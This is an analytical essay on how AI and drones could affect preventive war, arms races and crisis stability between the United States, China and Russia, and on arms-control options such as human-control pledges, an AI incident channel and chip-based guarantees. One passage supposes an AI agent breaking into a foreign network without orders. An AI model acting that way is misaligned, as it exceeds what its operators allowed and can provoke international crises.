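Nuclear weapons greatly increase the expected cost of a preventive war. If nuclear retaliation would do A ten times as much damage as the dispute is worth, a 1 per cent chance of it adds 0.1 to A's expected cost. This raises the joint cost to 0.2 and removes A's reason to attack. The next table gives the chance of retaliation at which A stops preferring war, for a smaller and a larger shift in power. In the last column, A believes it could avoid nine-tenths of the damage by finding and destroying some of B's missiles and intercepting the rest.

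| Fall in A's chance of winning if it waits | Retaliation costs ten times the stake | Retaliation costs as much as the stake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 40% |

AI could make preventive war more attractive in two ways. An attacker that expects little damage from retaliation will accept a much higher chance of it. An attacker also has more to lose by waiting if its rival is building a capability that could one day disarm it. Both effects depend on doubt about retaliation, and a large, well-hidden nuclear force would still be very hard to find and destroy.

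The usual argument about preventive war over AI concerns systems far more powerful than narrow ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that states would have a reason to attack if they believed that artificial general intelligence would let a rival dominate them, especially if the rival could not credibly promise to refrain. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* similarly applies Fearon's reasoning to superintelligence. In such cases, a state might expect to lose nearly all its chance of winning. A better swarm program that moved the odds by three percentage points (0.03) would be well below the 0.1 loss from war in the example.

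It is also unclear which major power should think of itself as declining. American companies have the strongest AI models, while China makes most of the world's commercial drones, so each government has some reason to fear losing ground and some reason to wait. War might not stop the shift in power, because a rival can keep copies of its software in many places, though it can't do the same with a drone factory.

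The closest recent case of preventive force came in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Israel said it was acting to stop Iran from getting a bomb. No major power has attacked another to stop its progress in AI. The United States has instead tried to slow China's progress by restricting sales of advanced chips. This fits the theory, since China, unlike Iran, could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

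### Misjudging what software can do

Leaders often see advantages that don't exist. Van Evera's *Causes of War* examines several conditions that make war more likely, including first-strike advantages and easy conquest. It concludes that most of these conditions are rare today, but that policymakers often wrongly believe they exist. Lecture notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2018) make a similar point about the advantage of moving first.

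Such errors can remove the bargaining range. If A and B each believe they have a 0.6 chance of winning, each will insist on at least 0.55. Their demands add up to 1.10 of something worth 1, so no deal can satisfy both. If each put its own chance at 0.52, their demands would add up to 0.94, leaving room for a deal.

AI makes states more likely to misjudge each other's strength because so much of its value is in software, which rivals can't count like tanks. Demonstrating a capability can also make it less effective. If a state reveals an unknown flaw in a rival's computers, the rival will fix it. If it shows that it can follow a rival's submarine, the rival will change how its submarines operate. States therefore have good reason to hide the capabilities that would most help them in bargaining.

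States can also misjudge their own technology. Horowitz expects early overconfidence in AI to give way to a trust gap, meaning too little trust in technology that works, and gives earlier examples of such distrust. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loading and repeating ones that already worked well. In a more recent survey, ground troops preferred air support from crewed aircraft even when drones had identical capabilities.

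Horowitz is writing about the people who use a technology. Their rivals can misjudge it too, with different effects.

| | Thinks the system is better than it is | Thinks the system is worse than it is |
|---|---|---|
| The state that owns it | Demands too much, or takes risks in a crisis | Settles for less than it could win |
| The rival | Gives way now, but may arm or prepare to strike early | Refuses demands that it lacks the strength to resist |

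Bargaining is most likely to fail when a state overrates its own system and its rival underrates it, because both then expect to do well in a war. This could easily happen early on, when the owner has seen impressive tests but its rival has only the owner's claims to go on. Horowitz worries that a military at this stage might believe AI gives it surveillance advantages and take more risks in a crisis. A president who doubts the software, however, could be less willing to risk the country's cities on it.

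A state that overrates a rival's new system is less likely to start a war now but more likely to build up its own weapons. According to Van Evera, secrecy makes this worse because planners who don't know an enemy's strength assume the worst, since underestimating it risks disaster while overestimating it only wastes money. The other side sees the resulting build-up and responds in the same way.

The wars of 2025 and 2026 have reduced some of this uncertainty. Every defence ministry has now seen how Shahed drones perform against modern air defences, so a government planning to overwhelm a rival with them would have real results to work from. There has been no such public test of tracking submarines or telling warheads from good decoys, the capabilities that could threaten a country's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

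### Small wars that draw in major powers

Smaller wars can also draw major powers into fighting each other. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) divides this process into stages. A smaller war begins, major powers back opposite sides, their involvement creates pressure to escalate, and their leaders either contain that pressure or fail to. The chance of a war between major powers is the product of the chances at each stage.

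The paper gives no numerical estimates, but invented figures show how small changes can multiply. Suppose there are ten such wars in a decade, major powers back opposite sides in 30 per cent of them, 10 per cent of those produce a dangerous confrontation, and leaders contain 95 per cent of the confrontations. The expected number of major-power wars is then 0.015 per decade. If AI raised the share of wars with major powers on opposite sides to 40 per cent, raised the share of those that produce a confrontation to 15 per cent, and cut the share of confrontations contained to 90 per cent, the expected number would rise fourfold to 0.06.

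Kempkey and colleagues think that AI could affect each of these stages. Cheap and deniable drones make it easier to help one side of a conflict. An autonomous weapon might hit a patron's ship or advisers by mistake, and fake videos could make it harder for leaders to find out what happened. But AI could also improve early warning and communication. Kempkey and colleagues are more confident that AI raises the overall risk than that the increase is large.

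Some of Kempkey and colleagues' own evidence counts strongly against their argument. The United States and the Soviet Union backed opposite sides in dozens of wars during the Cold War, and none led to a war between the two. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to good crisis management rather than a lack of danger. Leaders could talk to each other and usually had hours to decide, and both sides recognised certain limits. In a study of 58 cases in which great powers had committed themselves to defending an ally, the adversary escalated anyway 41 per cent of the time.

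A record of zero superpower wars is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If 40 smaller wars each had a 2 per cent chance of leading to a superpower war, there would still be a 45 per cent chance that none did. And the record is zero only for wars between the two superpowers. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea for more than two years after China entered a war that had begun between Koreans. China had no nuclear weapons then, so Korea is a poor guide to what would happen today, but it is the clearest example of a smaller war drawing in two of the three states discussed here.

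Kempkey and colleagues see the greatest danger in the South China Sea, which is also where a local incident could lead to war in the fewest steps. Chinese vessels regularly confront Philippine ones there, near a disputed reef called Second Thomas Shoal. The United States has a defence treaty with the Philippines, so if a Chinese drone sank a Philippine vessel, the United States could have to decide whether to go to war.

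They also say that India and Pakistan now have opposing great-power patrons for the first time. But in 1971 the Soviet Union supported India, and the United States sent an aircraft carrier towards the Bay of Bengal in support of Pakistan. India and Pakistan fought again in May 2025, both using drones, and agreed to a ceasefire within days. Neither China nor the United States joined the fighting.

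In the war in Ukraine, China supplies an estimated 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and the United States and its allies have armed Ukraine, but NATO and Russian forces have not gone to war with each other. Kempkey and colleagues note that Russia's earlier use of proxies in eastern Ukraine kept the conflict limited, and that tension with NATO rose sharply only when Russia sent in its own army in 2022. Deniable drones could help keep a conflict limited in the same way, as long as they don't lead patrons to enter many more conflicts.

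Small wars also spread military technology, and they can change which weapons a patron buys even if its own troops never fight. Russia and Ukraine have cut the time it takes to develop a new drone from years to months. In 2024, Ukraine's Avengers software, which searches drone video for military equipment, was reportedly flagging about 12,000 Russian targets a week. Russia, China, Iran and North Korea share what they learn, and North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian drone factory.

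### The American and Chinese drone competition

The United States and China are both developing drones to fly into battle alongside crewed fighters. According to UNIAN, summarising a 2026 report in *The New York Times*, China alarmed American officials by displaying drones designed to do this autonomously. The Pentagon concluded that its own programme was behind and pressed companies to move faster. The American company Anduril then began production three months ahead of schedule. American officials also say China is developing systems to let dozens of drones coordinate attacks without human involvement.

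This looks like the security dilemma, since one side displayed a weapon and the other sped up its own programme. But it is one episode, known mainly from American officials, who may want Congress to pay for more drones. It also shows only that the two sides armed, and nothing in the report suggests that either government became more ready to attack.

Whether to call this an arms race matters because, according to research that Kempkey and colleagues cite, arms races between established rivals are associated with a markedly higher probability of war. This may be partly because governments that expect a war buy weapons for it. Paul Scharre argued in 2021 that competition over military AI was not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon that states can count, and because military spending on it fell far short of the abnormal growth typical of arms races.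 He thought it looked more like an ordinary security dilemma. His spending evidence is now old, and several states have since increased their spending on autonomous systems. Drones are also easier to count than AI in general, so his argument that AI is not a countable weapon applies less to them.

Ordinary modernisation could explain much of the buying. Any army that watched the war in Ukraine would want more drones, whatever its rivals were doing. According to UNIAN's summary, India, Israel and Iran are among the countries investing in military AI, and France, Germany, Britain and Poland are rearming because they doubt America's commitment to NATO. India has its own rivalry with China, but the others have reasons to arm that are largely unrelated to the competition between China and the United States.

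The best way to tell a race from modernisation is to look at how each side responds to surprises. Suppose the United States planned to increase its drone spending by 10 per cent next year, then learned that China was spending far more than expected. It would be modernising if it kept to 10 per cent, and racing if it raised the figure to 25 per cent and cut it again when Chinese spending slowed. Anduril's earlier start is a small piece of evidence for a race, because China's progress reportedly prompted it.

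Comparisons with other countries would also help show how much the rivalry between China and the United States explains their drone purchases. It would explain a lot if only those two were buying drones designed to beat each other's air defences over the western Pacific, but little if states with no stake in the rivalry were buying the same kinds of drone at the same pace.

Even a genuine arms race can settle down. If each side answers every extra dollar of the other's spending with 50 cents of its own, the first dollar leads to only two dollars of spending in total. If each answers with $1.10, spending keeps growing until one of them can no longer afford it. Analysts can't yet estimate these responses for drones, partly because China publishes little about its military budget and partly because much of the money goes to software and factories that also serve civilian customers.

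## Agreements and restraints that fit these capabilities

Two rivals in an arms race could agree to stop, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with several kinds of weapon. Such agreements tend to work when both governments can define the weapon, count it and check the other's count, and when the agreement leaves each of them better off.

Long-range missiles meet the practical conditions for arms control fairly well because they need silos, trucks or submarines, which satellites can photograph and inspectors can visit. Swarm software is much harder to limit. An inspector could count 1,000 drones, and that night their owner could load software that lets them attack without anyone's approval.

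Small-scale cheating also matters more with software. A state that hides five launchers beyond a treaty limit of 700 gains very little, but hiding one copy of a banned hacking tool preserves the whole capability. Governments therefore have to limit software mainly through rules about how they use it and which targets they leave alone.

| | What a rival can count | What a limit could cover |
|---|---|---|
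| Nuclear missiles | Silos, trucks, submarines | Numbers |
| Missile defences | Interceptor sites, large radars, satellites | Numbers and locations |
| Drone swarms | Some of the drones, none of the software | Where they fly, and notice of exercises |
| Submarine tracking | Ships and some underwater drones | Where they patrol |
| Hacking tools | Nothing | Which systems are off limits |

Checking compliance matters less when armies have little use for the banned weapon. In 1995 governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, and the ban has largely held without inspectors. Checking would probably matter more for limits on drones, because drones might decide a war and blinding lasers were never likely to.

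### Treaties that counted weapons

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 was a legally binding limit on missile defence. The United States and the Soviet Union each promised "not to deploy ABM systems for a defense of the territory of its country". Golden Dome is intended to be such a defence. The treaty allowed each country 100 interceptors at each of two sites, and a 1974 protocol reduced the number of sites to one. The treaty also banned interceptors based at sea, in aircraft, on vehicles or in space. Each side checked the other's compliance mainly with its own satellites.

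These checks caught at least one serious violation. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, because a large radar inland could help to guide interceptors. In 1983 American satellites found an inland radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Soviet government admitted in 1989 that the radar broke the treaty, and later dismantled it. Satellites could not have found a violation that consisted only of better software for recognising decoys.

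President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in December 2001, and the treaty ended in June 2002. He wanted defences against countries like North Korea, which the treaty did not bind.

The old limit of 100 interceptors might not reassure China even if Washington brought it back. If each interceptor has a 50 per cent chance of success, 100 of them can destroy about 50 warheads. That mattered little to the Soviet Union, which had thousands. But if 40 Chinese warheads survived a first strike and were launched without decoys, only seven or eight would get through.

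New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It allowed each side 18 inspections a year, including checks of mobile launchers at their bases, so each side could know how many the other had without following them on patrol. This arrangement suits a period when AI may make launchers easier to find. But inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

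Trump, Xi and Putin held their countries' first three-way summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They promised to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" but set no timetable, and Putin said nobody would have to comply with the declaration (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). China still wants the United States and Russia to make deep cuts before it accepts any limit (Kang, *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*). China has a little over 600 warheads, while the other two have more than 5,000 each. A cap at present numbers would lock in China's disadvantage, and an equal cap would either require the other two to give up most of their weapons or allow China to build thousands more.

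### Promises to keep people in control

When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru in November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. This statement comes from an account of a conversation, so it has no legal force and provides no way to check compliance. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes a deal to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which would also rule out software that sorts readings from early-warning satellites.

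Human control can mean that a person must approve each launch, or only that a person can stop a launch a machine has begun. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) finds broad support for human control of nuclear decisions, but reports that states have not clearly defined which actions must stay under human oversight.

*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. It also proposes that armed forces report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations and that independent auditors check that use. No government is likely to let a rival's auditors examine its launch system. A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launch could still hold without outside audits, because most leaders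 want to keep control of their own weapons. A state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike has the most reason to break that promise.

Trump and Xi may have gone further in Shenzhen. The next day, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also described the agreement as covering any "major military operation", which is much narrower. Under the broad version, a Phalanx gun in automatic mode would violate the agreement whenever it fired. The narrow version might allow two drone swarms to start shooting at each other without orders, as long as a person had sent them on patrol.

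Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The Chinese account of the meeting, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), is more general. Xi calls on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control.

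### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. The talks cover weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that some autonomous weapons do not use AI and that many military drones are not autonomous.

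On 21 November 2026 the convention's review conference gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The conference did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, which 163 states had called for in a UN committee vote the month before, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Supporters could try to negotiate a treaty outside the convention, but it would not bind a major power that refused to join.

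These talks are mainly about protecting civilians and soldiers, so even a strong treaty might do little to prevent war between major powers. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people. A ban on targeting people would still allow swarms that attack radars, ships and bombers. Banning unpredictable weapons would do more for crisis stability, since neither side can predict how its swarm would react to a rival's. But inspectors would struggle to enforce either rule after an attack, because they couldn't tell from a destroyed radar whether a person or a machine had chosen it as a target.

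### The channel for AI incidents

During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ mainly in that the American one uses Trump's term "super intelligence". Both announcements are political commitments, and neither defines an incident.

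The two governments had promised another exchange by November. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said it would advance the dialogue, which would also cover ways of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports.

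Talks between the United States and China in Switzerland in 2024 went badly. The Los Angeles Times reports that Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to American export controls. In 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview alarmed them, both governments became more interested in a channel for such talks.

The channel could help most when an AI agent breaks into a foreign network without orders. If Washington warned Beijing before Chinese technicians found the agent, its explanation would be more believable than a denial afterwards, because a government that was spying would normally keep quiet. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that such break-ins are a likely reason to use the channel. He adds that each government would first need its companies to report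 serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree which ones to share.

A crisis communication channel is useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined a call between the two countries' defence ministers.

### Leaving nuclear forces alone

The major powers could promise not to hack each other's nuclear command systems. With fewer intrusions, they would have fewer chances to mistake spying for preparation for an attack. A victim would notice cheating only if it found the intruder's code, and it would then have to work out who had planted it. It might also keep quiet to avoid revealing how it had found the intruder.

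A ban that mostly worked would make each remaining intrusion more alarming. In the earlier Taiwan example, finding American code was weak evidence of a coming attack as long as such spying was common. If a ban stopped most of this spying, but a state planning an attack would ignore the ban, the same discovery would be much stronger evidence.

The larger obstacle is that nuclear and conventional forces share many systems. An American commander defending Taiwan would want to disrupt the radars that guide Chinese missiles at American ships, even if those radars also provided nuclear warning. A ban limited to the links that carry nuclear launch orders would be easier to accept but would leave early-warning systems open to attack.

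A similar promise could keep drones away from nuclear bases. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, such as reactors and enrichment plants, and they exchange lists of these sites every January. Missile silos and bomber bases are also in known places, so listing them would reveal little. Radars and guards could detect a violation, but they might not identify who sent the drone if someone launched it from a nearby lorry.

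The main objection is that a country could safely launch conventional attacks from a protected base. Ukraine would not have agreed to spare the Russian bombers that were firing missiles at its cities. Kimball counts an Indian strike in the 2025 war with Pakistan as an attack on nuclear-related infrastructure. An Indian air marshal denied at the time that India had hit one suspected nuclear site, so even under a clear rule, states could dispute what an attacker had meant to hit.

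Protected patrol areas for submarines would have a worse drawback, because an enemy would know where to look. If the United States promised to keep its submarines within a protected area of one million square kilometres, an enemy that broke the agreement could cover that area with fewer than 9,000 of the underwater drones described earlier, instead of the 230,000 it would otherwise need. China would give away less, since its submarines already stay near home, but its neighbours would object to a protected area in the South China Sea that looked like a territorial claim. Navies could find some of the drones that entered a protected area, but quiet ones might go unnoticed for months.

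### Notice of large exercises

Governments could warn each other before flying large numbers of drones together, so that nobody mistakes an exercise for an attack. They already do this with missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, and China warned the United States before firing one into the Pacific in September 2024.

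The rule should depend on how many drones are in the air, because an observer can't see how autonomous they are. Radars and satellites would probably detect an undeclared exercise with 1,000 drones, though a government could split it into several smaller ones. Russia seems to have done something like this in 2017. It said 12,700 troops would take part in an exercise with Belarus, just below the 13,000 at which European rules required it to invite observers, but Western officials estimated that far more took part.

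An announced exercise can also hide preparations for an attack. In February 2022 Russia held an exercise in Belarus, then used troops from it to invade Ukraine. Advance notice of exercises therefore helps most when neither side wants a war, which is also when a false alarm would do the most needless harm.

### A cap on interceptors in orbit

A cap on orbital interceptors comes closest to a traditional arms treaty. It could save Russia and China some money on new missiles and anti-satellite weapons, and save the United States some money on defending against them. Countries can count satellites with telescopes and radar, but they can't always tell an interceptor from a communications satellite that way, so inspectors might have to examine satellites before launch. A complete ban would be easier to check, because a single interception test from orbit would violate it.

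North Korea is the hardest problem for such a treaty. A cap of 1,560 satellites would, by CBO's figures, let the United States defend against only two missiles launched together, far fewer than North Korea is expected to have. The United States would also give up a planned weapon that its rivals have not deployed, so it would want something in return, such as limits on anti-satellite weapons.

### Guarantees built into chips

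Some researchers hope to verify limits on software by building checks into computer chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe attaching a secure processor to an AI chip. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had done or prevent the chip from breaking agreed rules. A state could then give a rival evidence that it had followed a limit.

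Rivals would first have to trust the processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs could each build a processor for the same device, which would lock itself if the two outputs disagreed. International staff would watch the factories and examine a random sample of the finished devices. If they tested one device in 1,000, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one if 1,000 were compromised, but only a 1 per cent chance if ten were. Other checks might catch the smaller number, but Aarne and Petrie note that a single compromised device might be enough to smuggle out a powerful model.

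This plan suits large AI models much better than drones. Aarne and Petrie focus on the most powerful chips, while a drone needs only a small processor to recognise a truck. Anyone can also already download capable hacking models and run them on existing chips, which lack the new guarantees. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable doubted that an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, would work for AI, because private companies lead AI development. In its policy options, the federation favours gradual steps such as incident reporting and shared norms.

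### What a state can do alone

A state can reduce several of these dangers without waiting for an agreement, by putting bombers in shelters, hiding its launchers better and adding separate backups to its command system. These steps need no inspectors and still work if a rival cheats. Suppose they allow 100 of the invented state's 200 missiles to survive an attack, instead of 40. If damage is proportional to the number of surviving missiles, its rival would gain from striking first only if it thought the chance of being attacked was above 50 per cent, up from 20 per cent.

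A state whose missiles can survive an attack also has less need to launch them on warning. Kimball recommends moving away from plans for prompt nuclear retaliation. But a government that gives up launch on warning while its missiles are still easy to destroy could make an attack more tempting, so it needs to protect them first. Once the missiles are safe, giving up launch on warning benefits the state even if its rival doubts the change, because its own leaders no longer have to act on an alarm within minutes.

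These unilateral steps probably do more against hacking and better tracking than a treaty could, because nobody can count the software involved. They are less useful against missile defence. Shelters and backups would help more Chinese missiles survive a first strike, but those missiles would still have to get past American interceptors. A cap on interceptors would reduce China's need for decoys, more missiles and anti-satellite weapons, but China can't impose one on the United States.
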